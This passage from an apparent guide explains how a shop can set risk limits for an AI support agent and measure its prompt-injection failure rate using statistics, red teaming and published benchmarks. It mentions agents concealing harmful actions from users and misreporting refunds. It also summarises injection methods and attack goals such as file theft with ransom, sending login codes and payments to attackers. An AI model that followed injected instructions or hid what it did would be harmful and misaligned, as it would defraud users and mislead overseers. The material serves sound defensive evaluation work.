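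The agent's behaviour also depends on more than the model. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer, who led the latest update of the AI Agent Index, says that behaviours critical to safety come from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as its model. ASD (2026) advises organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks and deploy them in stages, which also means deciding task by task what to allow. A limit on an action remains valid when the model changes, because leaked records cost the shop the same whichever version leaked them.

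A risk tolerance is the failure rate or loss that the organisation has decided in advance to accept for a given action. To give testers a maximum failure rate, the shop divides the number of incidents it would accept by the number of attacks it expects in the same period. If it accepts $1,000 a month in refund fraud, or five refunds averaging $200, and expects 200 attacks, the maximum is 2.5%. The agent's failure rate of 2% is within that limit.

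If the shop accepts one export in ten years and expects 200 attacks a month, or 24,000 over that time, at most 1 attack in 24,000 may succeed. The assumed success rate of 2% is 480 times too high. Even Claude Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark would mean 24 exports in ten years, though the benchmark's attacks are not the ones the shop receives. Demonstrating a rate of 1 in 24,000 would take tens of thousands of test attacks, so removing the export permission is probably easier.

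The wording of the tolerance greatly affects the permitted rate. "One export in ten years" is an average, so an agent that exactly meets it has a 63% chance of at least one export in that time. If the owner means "no more than a 10% chance of any export in ten years", the permitted rate falls to about 1 in 228,000.

Megas and colleagues advise companies to re-evaluate their tolerance for AI risk frequently, because threats and defences keep changing. The required success rate needs re-evaluating just as often, even when the tolerance stays the same. If attacks double to 400 a month, an agent that only just met the required rate will now fall short of it, even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

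### How far to trust the numbers

The arithmetic is easy, but all its inputs are weak. The shop can count only the attacks it recognises, and successful fraud is the kind it is most likely to miss. Attacks don't arrive at a steady rate either. Once an attacker has a wording that works, the number of attacks and their success rate can rise together. The formula can't predict that, but the shop can work out a few scenarios:

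| Scenario | Attacks in a month | Success rate | Fraudulent refunds | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quiet month | 20 | 1% | 0.2 on average | $40 |
| Planning assumption | 200 | 2% | 4 | $800 |
| A working e-mail spreads | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | $200,000 |

The 50% comes from the 2025 attack on ChatGPT. Even a range as wide as $40 to $200,000 is useful, because it changes what the shop should worry about. Whether one successful e-mail can spread for a month before anyone notices matters far more than whether the normal rate is 2% or 3%.

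Averages are even less helpful for rare, large losses. The $500,000 per export could be the average of nine incidents that cost $100,000 each and one that costs $4.1 million. A shop with $1 million in reserve would survive any one of the smaller incidents but go bankrupt after the large one, so it should plan for the $4.1 million case separately.

Many companies record such risks in a red-amber-green matrix, which assigns a colour to each combination of likelihood and damage. Suppose "likely" means more than once a year and "severe" means more than $100,000. At a 2% success rate, the export is likely and severe, so it is red. If the shop cuts the rate to 0.1%, the expected number of exports falls from 48 a year to 2.4, but the export is still red. The colour doesn't show this twentyfold improvement or give testers a rate to test against.

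Giving dollar figures as ranges shows the uncertainty and keeps the scale. This answers most of the fair objection that dollar figures built on guesses are falsely precise, and that a matrix at least gets managers to discuss the risk. Official guidance doesn't settle which to use. Megas and colleagues write that AI's unpredictability calls for different methods of calculating and prioritising risk, but the entry in their draft doesn't supply a formula.

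### What insurance covers

Companies often insure against losses that are rare and too large to absorb, but insurers are now reconsidering whether to cover AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three exclusions for commercial general liability policies, which pay for claims that other people bring against a business. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, and the other two remove parts of that cover. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition of generative AI includes any trained system able to create "content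 or responses", so it would include the shop's agent.

The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors or cover professional errors. It applies to almost any use of AI, and even to a policyholder's failure to notice that somebody else's content came from AI.

It is unclear how many policies contain such terms. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have gone from "discussing to implementing" exclusions. But Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO wording, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting it. The lawyer Alana McMullin said in the same publication that older policies may still cover AI losses because they don't exclude them, and that no leading court case yet shows how judges will read the new clauses.

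Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests that cyber or property insurance may still cover business interruption involving AI. Some insurers sell explicit AI cover, but it may not suit a company that uses AI but doesn't develop it. For example, Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* describes an Axa XL policy addition for businesses that develop their own generative models. It covers risks such as manipulated training data.

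General liability insurance is irrelevant to the refunds, since the $800 is the shop's own money. A cyber policy might cover claims from customers whose records leaked, if it has no AI exclusion. Until the insurer confirms this in writing, the shop should plan to pay the $500,000 itself.

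## Measuring a failure rate when runs differ

The shop has set two limits for its support agent. At most 2.5% of attempts at refund fraud may succeed, and at most 1 in 24,000 attempts to export the customer records. To check the agent against these limits, the shop has to estimate its true rates by running tests, counting how many attacks succeed, and working out which rates could plausibly have produced that count.

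### What a count can show

Suppose testers send the agent 300 different fraudulent e-mails and it pays six refunds. The attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve their goal) is 2%, which is below the limit. But another 300 e-mails of the same kind might produce three refunds or ten. If the e-mails are an independent random sample of the fraud the shop expects, the number of refunds follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 300 tosses of a biased coin.

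The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the measured failure rate and *n* is the number of tests. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of *p̂*. If testers repeated the *n* tests many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) noted that most question-and-answer tests of language models still came without error bars, and recommended reporting the standard error beside every score.

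This simple interval works badly when failures are rare. If ten tests produce no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if ten tests had proved that the agent never fails. The Wilson interval avoids this. With *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For six refunds in 300 tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 4.3%. The shop's limit of 2.5% lies inside that interval, so the shop can't yet tell whether its agent meets the limit. The closer the measured rate is to the limit, the more tests the shop needs. If the measured rate stayed at 2%, it would need about 3,750 tests to bring the upper end of the interval down to 2.5%, compared with about 420 at a measured rate of 1%.

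A small test gives only a rough estimate of a failure rate. In an example from NIST's statistics handbook, four items in a sample of 20 are defective. Even at 90% confidence, the exact binomial interval for the true defect rate runs from 7% to 40%.

### When nothing fails

The formula is simpler when no test fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

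If 300 tests are all clean, the failure rate is probably under 1%. If it were exactly 1%, all 300 would be clean only about 5% of the time. (The Wilson interval has an upper limit of 1.3% for the same result, because it splits the 5% between its upper and lower ends.) Ten clean replays of a fraudulent e-mail are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

The rule is also useful for interpreting suppliers' results. If the tests were independent, the bound is about 0.4% for Anthropic's auto mode, based on 720 failed attacks, and about 2.3% for Claude Opus 5, based on 129 browser scenarios in which no attack worked.

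For the export limit of 1 in 24,000, the shop would need about 72,000 clean tests, as many e-mails as its customers send in 72 days. A single successful export would raise the requirement to about 114,000 tests, and the stricter limit of 1 in 228,000 would require 684,000 clean tests. A program can send 72,000 e-mails, but writing 72,000 genuinely different attacks is much harder, and only independent tests count under the rule.

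### When the attacker can try again

An attacker who fails can usually send another e-mail. If every attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

At *p* = 2% and *k* = 25, this is about 40%. But the average could be 2% because 2% of fraudulent e-mails work every time and the rest never do, rather than because every attack has a 2% chance. Then an attacker who keeps resending the same e-mail gains nothing, and the share of e-mails that ever succeed stays at 2%. All three agents in the table below would get the same score in a test that tried each e-mail once.

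| How the failures are distributed | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 25 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every e-mail works on 2% of runs | 2% | 9.6% | 40% |
| 10% of e-mails work on 20% of runs | 2% | 6.7% | 10% |
| 2% of e-mails work on every run | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If an agent's average failure rate is 2%, repeating an attack 25 times succeeds for between 2% and 40% of e-mails, depending on how the failures are distributed. The formula gives the highest value, 40%.

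The difference also affects what the shop should do. A cap on the number of attempts per customer helps a lot if every e-mail has a small chance of working. It does little if a few e-mails always work, but engineers can then find those e-mails and study what they have in common. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the group behind the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, makes the same point about legitimate tasks. A targeted remedy is possible when an agent always fails on the same identifiable tasks, but not when it fails on different tasks each time.

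### An experiment with 25 attempts

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured the effect of repetition on an agent. It used AgentDojo, a test environment that researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs built. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has its own tools and invented data, such as an inbox or an account balance.

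A test in AgentDojo pairs a user task with an injection task. The user might ask the agent to pay a bill, while the data it reads contains a hidden instruction to send money to an attacker. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated accounts and inboxes to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether the attacker got the money. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an attack that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

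CAISI's experiment, which NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported in January 2025, used five injection tasks:

- sending a harmless e-mail to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious script
- sending a stranger a two-factor login code
- sending a personalised phishing e-mail to everyone the user was meeting that day
- e-mailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom

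On a single attempt, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times and counted it as successful if it worked at least once, the average rose to 80%.

The agent ran on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, so neither figure describes current agents, and the pattern is more informative. If every attempt had succeeded independently with a probability of 57%, practically all the attacks would have worked within 25 attempts. Only 80% did, so about a fifth failed all 25 times. The agent consistently resisted some attacks and was erratic or consistently weak against others. The average also hid differences between tasks. Running the malicious script was dangerous and often succeeded, while stealing files succeeded less often but would do great harm. NIST therefore recommends looking at each task separately, which fits the shop's decision to set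 one limit for refunds and another for exports.

Later models show the same mixture. Claude Opus 4.6's failure rate in a graphical interface was 17.8% on one attempt. If attempts were independent, the rate would approach 100% after 200, but it reached 78.6%. With safeguards on, it was 57.1%, according to VentureBeat. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Schneier on Security reports rates for Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, where independence would give 3.0%. For Opus 4.8, the rates are 0.5% and 5.5%, where independence would give 7.2%. Rounding is too small to explain these gaps. The formula therefore gives a cautious estimate for such systems, and a rate measured over the number of attempts an attacker can make is better.

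### More repeats or more scenarios

With a budget of 300 runs, the shop could try 300 e-mails once each or 12 e-mails 25 times each. Suppose that 2% of fraudulent e-mails always work and the rest never do. A set of 12 has a 78% chance of containing none that work. All 300 runs would then be clean, and a careless tester would report a failure rate below 1%. With 300 different e-mails, the chance of missing them all is only about 0.2%. Repeating an e-mail shows how often that one works, but the shop has to try different e-mails to find out how many others work.

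Miller expresses the trade-off in a formula. If testers run each of *n* scenarios *K* times, the variance of the average score, which is the square of its standard error, is

(*V*between + *V*within/*K*)/*n*

Here *V*between is the variance caused by some scenarios being harder than others, and *V*within is the average variance between runs of the same scenario. Running each scenario more times reduces only the contribution from *V*within. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across scenarios, running each one twice cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of scenarios takes as many runs as running each one twice, but cuts the variance by half.

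The shop should therefore start by testing many different e-mails, then repeat the ones that produced a refund and a sample of those that didn't. When it calculates how often an e-mail works, it should leave out the run that led the testers to choose that e-mail. Otherwise an e-mail that succeeds only once in a hundred runs will look more dangerous than it is.

NIST published guidance on this in February 2026, in report AI 800-3. NIST's summary of the report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions, and its interval is wider because the test contains only a sample of them. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.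 The shop needs generalized accuracy to predict losses, since tomorrow's e-mails aren't in its test set.

The report recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. NIST applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two groups of questions, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The average hid a difference between the groups: on the table questions, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their performance varied more between questions. The method also often gives narrower intervals, though it depends on more assumptions about the data. For a shop with 300 tests and six failures, a Wilson interval and a list of the six e-mails are probably enough.

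How many repeat runs to require is still under discussion. According to the Princeton comment, NIST's January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, treats the number of runs per question mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. The comment's signatories want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. Their argument is good for agents that act without human review, because an average from single runs can't distinguish the three agents in the table above. But on a fixed budget, running each task five times means testing a fifth as many tasks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft is voluntary and covers only one type of evaluation.

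Honest customers need the agent to succeed every time, so what matters to them is the chance that all runs succeed. An agent that handles a certain request correctly on 90% of runs has only a 59% chance of doing so five times in a row. Evaluators write pass@*k* for the chance of at least one success in *k* runs and pass^*k* for the chance that all *k* succeed. Rabanser and colleagues found a clear gap between the two, which a supplier can hide by quoting only pass@*k*.

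### Refusals that change between runs

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and testers often check each request only once. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) examined how much a single check can miss. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B). Each model answered every prompt 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures from 0 to 1 and five random seeds. Another language model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label.

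The 24.9% average includes cases where only one label in 20 was unusual, and many changes were between refusal and partial help, so it does not mean that a quarter of harmful requests succeed. When Larsen used only two labels, the average fell to 17.8% if partial help counted as compliance and to 11.4% if it counted as refusal. Full compliance appeared at least once for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, or 13%. For those 454, though, an attacker would typically have needed only about two tries.

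The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. For one model, about 89% of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, perhaps because its training left it unclear whether reproducing a text is harmful. None of the 15 self-harm prompts was unstable, but with so few prompts the upper bound on the true share is still 18%.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 more than doubled the average share of prompts whose label changed across five seeds, from 7.8% to 19.4%. For Llama, a single run matched the majority label of five runs on 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends low temperatures where safety matters most, which is possible only if the supplier still lets users set the temperature.

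Miller explains that lowering the temperature just to make test results steadier is a mistake. Suppose a shop's AI agent answers refund requests with one word and, at the temperature used with customers, has a 30% probability of approving each fraudulent request. At temperature zero, it will almost always refuse, so the test will show almost no failures. The shop should test with the settings it uses in production.

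All four models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Larsen leaves open whether larger models behave the same way, so the shop can't assume his percentages apply if its agent runs on a larger commercial model. The judge also caused some of the changes. It should have given five identical labels whenever a model gave five identical answers to a prompt at temperature zero, but its labels differed for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5.

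### When the judge makes mistakes

Few companies can pay people to read thousands of test conversations. Automated evaluation, in which software grades the answers, often relies on another language model as the judge, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) notes. Two numbers describe such a judge. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it recognises, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it marks as failures. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relationship, which in these terms is

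measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the shop runs 10,000 tests and the agent fails 200 of them (2%). A judge with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate will catch 190 of the 200 failures and wrongly flag 98 of the 9,800 harmless conversations. The measured rate is then 288 in 10,000, or about 2.9%, so the shop would reject an agent that is within its limit of 2.5%. Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. If a judge never raises a false alarm but misses a fifth of failures, a true rate of 3% will be measured as 2.4%, and the shop would approve an agent that it should reject.

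Testers can reverse the calculation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes the correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for a failure rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, (0.0288 − 0.01)/(0.95 − 0.01) gives back 2%. But nobody knows the judge's error rates exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes estimating them from a sample of conversations that people have labelled (a calibration set) and including the uncertainty of those estimates in the final interval.

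That uncertainty can be large. If the judge flags two of 200 conversations that people have labelled harmless, the estimated false-positive rate is 1%, but its Wilson interval runs from 0.3% to 3.6%. Across that interval, the corrected failure rate ranges from about 2.8% to below zero, which is impossible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is barely better than chance, because the denominator is close to zero. Measuring rare failures requires a large calibration set even when the judge is good.

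The same paper notes that testers can in principle reuse a calibration set for another model if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. Larsen's results give a reason to doubt that the rates will match. Pairs of identical Llama answers received different labels 0.44% of the time, and pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 answers 3.61% of the time. The shop should therefore recheck its judge when it changes the model behind its agent.

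When failures are rare, false alarms are the main problem. At the export limit of 1 in 24,000, the judge in the example would flag about 240 harmless conversations for every real export. The shop doesn't need a judge for this, since ordinary code can check the log to see whether the export tool ran. Code can check refunds in the same way, because the testers know which of their e-mails were fraudulent. A judge is more useful for checking the wording of replies, for example to find promises of compensation that the shop's policy doesn't allow.

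Test cases can also be wrong. In the airline customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used, earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. An agent that does the right thing in such a task gets a failing mark. Somebody should read the failed conversations and a sample of the successful ones before calculating an interval.

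### Tests that resemble each other

To reach 300 tests quickly, the shop might write 30 fraud stories and have a language model reword each one ten times. If the agent treats all ten versions of a story alike, the shop has only 30 independent tests. If the agent passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is then about 10% instead of 1%.

Statisticians call such groups clusters and account for them with a clustered standard error, which adds a term for how strongly results within a cluster are correlated. Miller calculated it for real tests of Anthropic's models. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when he treated every question as independent. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having about a ninth as many independent questions. On a mathematics test that translates each question into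 several languages, the clustered standard error was nearly twice the unclustered one.

AgentDojo has this structure too. Its 629 security tests combine each of 97 user tasks with every injection task in the same setting, with 27 injection tasks in all. The banking setting, for example, has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which make 144 tests. If one injection task is to send money to a stranger, an agent that never does so may pass all 16 tests with that task for the same reason. An interval calculated as if the 629 tests were independent would be too narrow.

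When no test fails, the clustered formula can't be used because there is no variation to measure. The tester has to judge how many tests count as independent from how they were written. For the shop, the safe choice is to apply the rule of three to the number of fraud stories, ignoring the rewordings.

In *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found another case in which the average stayed steady while individual answers changed, this time in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it token by token. On one multiple-choice benchmark, average accuracy varied across batch sizes with a standard deviation of only about 1.5 percentage points, but for about 12% of questions, the model was right in one run and wrong in another with a different batch size. The shop's model probably works differently, but the shop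 can easily save the result for each e-mail as well as the total.

### Inputs unlike the tests

All these intervals apply only to inputs like the ones in the test, so they don't cover an attack that arrives by another route. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with 13 models in AgentDojo by putting the same malicious text either in a tool's output or in its description, which tells the model what the tool does. Gemini 3 Flash followed the attacker's instructions in 8.8% of tests when they were in the output and 74.6% when they were in the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% for the output and 6.8% for the description.

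Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 changed order, so a company choosing the safer model could have chosen differently depending on where the testers put the text. Testing only tool outputs underestimated the worse of the two rates by a median of just 1.4 points, but a few models with large gaps raised the mean to 9.1. A company can't know in advance whether its model is one of those few. Some defences also protected against one route better than the other. Repeating the user's request to the model greatly reduced attacks through tool outputs, but the model remained much more exposed through descriptions.

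A model's weakness was partly predictable across tasks. When Sakib and colleagues used results from three of AgentDojo's settings to predict which route was riskier in the fourth, they were right 76.9% of the time. Roughly one prediction in four was wrong, so the shop shouldn't rely on them for an expensive action.

VentureBeat's figures show how much a single model's failure rate can depend on the setting. The attack that often worked on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Testing only the coding agent would have missed the vulnerability in the graphical interface.

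The shop's customers can reach the agent through e-mails, delivery notes and the agent's memory, so the 300 e-mails cover only one of three routes, and the shop needs a separate count for each. The e-mails its testers wrote are also not a random sample of what fraudsters will send, because fraudsters keep using the wordings that work. CAISI's own attacks, designed for the model it was testing, succeeded far more often than AgentDojo's standard ones, and no interval calculated from the standard attacks would have predicted the difference.

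## Adversarial testing before and after release

The shop's 2% estimate came from testing the agent on 300 fraudulent e-mails that testers had written in advance. A real fraudster reads the agent's reply and changes the next e-mail. In red teaming, people or programs play the attacker and adapt to the system's responses in the same way, to find attacks that a fixed list misses because nobody has thought of them yet.

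### The order of a campaign

The testers start from the threat model and turn each harmful action into an outcome that software can check. For the shop, these outcomes are a refund on an order that doesn't qualify, any use of the export tool, a reply containing another customer's address, and a memory note promising a customer special treatment. The testers don't need to guess how an attacker would cause them.

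They then build a copy of the agent with the same model version, instructions, settings, filters and tools as the one that answers customers, but with invented customers and orders. The refund tool writes to a dummy ledger, and outgoing e-mails go to a test mailbox. The copy should not be able to reach any real account, because agents under test have broken into real systems.

Before the attacks begin, the testers set aside some of their fraud scenarios for a final test. They run the rest as a fixed suite, together with ordinary requests from honest customers. No attempt at refund fraud will succeed against an agent whose refund tool is broken, but the agent will also fail to refund honest customers, so the testers need the ordinary requests to detect the fault.

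Next, the red team attacks the copy. After each attempt, a script compares the ledger, mailbox, export log and memory with their earlier state. The agent's reply is poor evidence of what happened, since the agent may tell a customer that a refund is impossible after the tool has paid it.

After engineers fix what the red team found, the testers repeat each successful attack many times, along with the honest requests. They then run the stories they locked away to check whether the fixes also work against unfamiliar attacks, since engineers who have studied the same attacks for two weeks may fix only those. The agent would have to withstand about 120 independent stories without a failure to show a fraud rate below 2.5%. If the engineers change the agent in response to this final test, the next one needs new stories. The old stories go into the regression suite, a fixed set of tests that the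 shop reruns after each change.

The shop keeps the copy after release and continues to attack it, because attackers find new methods even while the agent stays the same.

### Attacks designed for the model

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute measured how much more often attacks succeed when attackers adapt them to the target. As NIST reported in January 2025, they attacked the AgentDojo agent from the 25-attempt experiment, built on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. This model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. The red team then developed new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in the simulated office and tried them on tasks it had held back, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings.

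The percentages are too old to describe current agents, but the experiment's method is still instructive. Only the attacks changed between the two measurements. The red team tested them on tasks it had held back, so their success can't be explained merely by a fit to the tasks used to develop them.

Newer models show the same effect. Gray Swan's Shade is an automated attacker that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported results for an earlier version of Shade and a stronger one trained for longer on more varied attacks. Each version had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning ("thinking") switched on.

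| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, injection safeguards on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less safe against the stronger one. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that Opus 5 was "very hard to prompt inject successfully". That matched the evidence available at the time, but the stronger attacker changed the result within two months.

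The test shows that a low rate against one attacker can be a poor guide to the rate against the next. But the 90.9% is not a forecast either. The stronger attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios, so the test lacked the held-out tasks that made CAISI's experiment convincing. Anthropic also points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of a deployment and risk detection with every attempt.

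### What different testers find

A fixed test suite takes fewer resources than any other kind of test. It can run overnight and shows whether an old weakness has returned, but it will miss any attack it doesn't include.

Automated attackers can find new wordings fairly cheaply. If one support case costs 5 cents in model fees, 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios cost the shop $400, plus the cost of running the attacker. A summary on the aggregator site Plushcap describes a 30-minute test, approximately, of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the open tool promptfoo. Plain requests for harmful content succeeded 4.3% of the time, rewritten requests 61.0%, and attacks spread over several messages 78.5%. These rates don't apply to refund fraud, but they show that automated rewriting can quickly find weaknesses that plain requests miss.

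An automated attacker tries to produce only the outcomes that people have specified. A human specialist may notice one they left out, such as the agent sending a replacement kettle to a customer who has already had a refund. The shop's customer-service staff are also useful testers because they know which stories dishonest customers tell. But people work slowly, so they will rarely find a failure that appears on one run in 500, and a week of a specialist's time will usually cost far more than the automated runs.

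The results also depend on who takes part. Gray Swan ran a public competition in indirect prompt injection and later found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios. Each of the four most widely effective groups was the work of a single participant. A shop that hires one specialist for four weeks may therefore learn less than one that hires four specialists for a week each.

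### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that Gray Swan organised with AI developers and the UK and US government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The prize money came to less than $5 per successful attack, excluding the cost of running the models and the platform.

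The organisers built 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that use tools such as a shop's order system, 15 for programming agents and 8 for agents that operate a graphical interface. The final rates exclude the four scenarios from a trial round. In each scenario, the attacker could write part of one item the agent would read, such as an e-mail, a file or a web page. An attack succeeded if the agent took a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, left no sign of it in its final answer to the user. Software usually checked the action, and a language model judged the answer.

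Participants found attacks that worked against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models look more vulnerable when the results are counted by scenario. At least one attack worked against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

These rates do not reliably predict how many of the shop's 200 monthly attacks would end in fraudulent refunds. Multiplying them out gives between one and 17, but the shop's conditions differ from those in which the rates were measured. Some of the differences would raise the rate and others would lower it.

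Unlike a fraudster, the participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn.

That description understates the risk to a company when an attacker already has a working message. The rates are successes divided by all attempts, including early drafts that participants abandoned. When the organisers reran a selection of successful attacks, those that had broken a Claude or GPT model worked on the same model again at least half the time. Once a fraudster finds such an e-mail, its success rate could be closer to 50% than to 0.5%.

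The rates are also lower because an attempt counts only if the agent conceals the harmful action in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of these also met the judge's test for concealment. The shop loses $200 whether or not the agent's reply mentions the refund. Most models also ran with thinking disabled, which few companies would choose for a difficult task, and none had the shop's instructions, refund rules or spending cap.

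The competition is more useful for choosing attacks. The organisers tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also notes this asymmetry. If the shop can test only a few hundred known attacks, it should prefer those that have worked on strong models.

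### Reading the suppliers' figures

Suppliers publish injection results in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. One card can contain very different figures for the same model, as Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 does. In this table, a scenario counts as broken if at least one permitted attempt succeeded.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Injection safeguards | Result |
|---|---:|---|---|
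| Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Off | 0.1% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | 10 | Off | 0.7% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Off | 1.0% |
| Browser | 10 | Off | 10 of 110 broken |
| Browser | 10 | On | 0 of 110 broken |
| Graphical interface, Shade | 200 | Off | 2 of 14 broken |
| Graphical interface, Shade | 200 | On | 2 of 14 broken |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | Off | 38 of 40 broken |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | On | 36 of 40 broken |

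The 0% and 95% figures are both accurate, so a salesperson and a critic could truthfully quote very different results. The shop's agent most resembles the tool-use scenarios in the Gray Swan benchmark, where Fable 5.1's rate was 0.0% even with 15 attempts. This result is encouraging, but the attacks came from earlier competitions and nobody had adapted them to Fable 5.1.

Comparisons between suppliers are harder. On the same benchmark, the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% with 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without their injection safeguards, while other companies' models ran in their public versions, which may have included some safeguards. The benchmark can also be unfair to models used in the competitions, because participants designed attacks for them, so Anthropic left those models out of its comparison.

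OpenAI's figures use a different scale. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message, and 97.13% of indirect ones. The failure rate for indirect injections is therefore 2.87%, but it can't be ranked against Anthropic's because the number of attempts isn't given. OpenAI wrote in September that the larger GPT-6 Astra was "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

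Security vendors also publish test results. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and uses software to check whether each attack succeeded. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider and says its benchmark is the only one known to succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon. Because PromptArmor sells security products, it benefits when models look weak, whereas developers benefit when they look strong.

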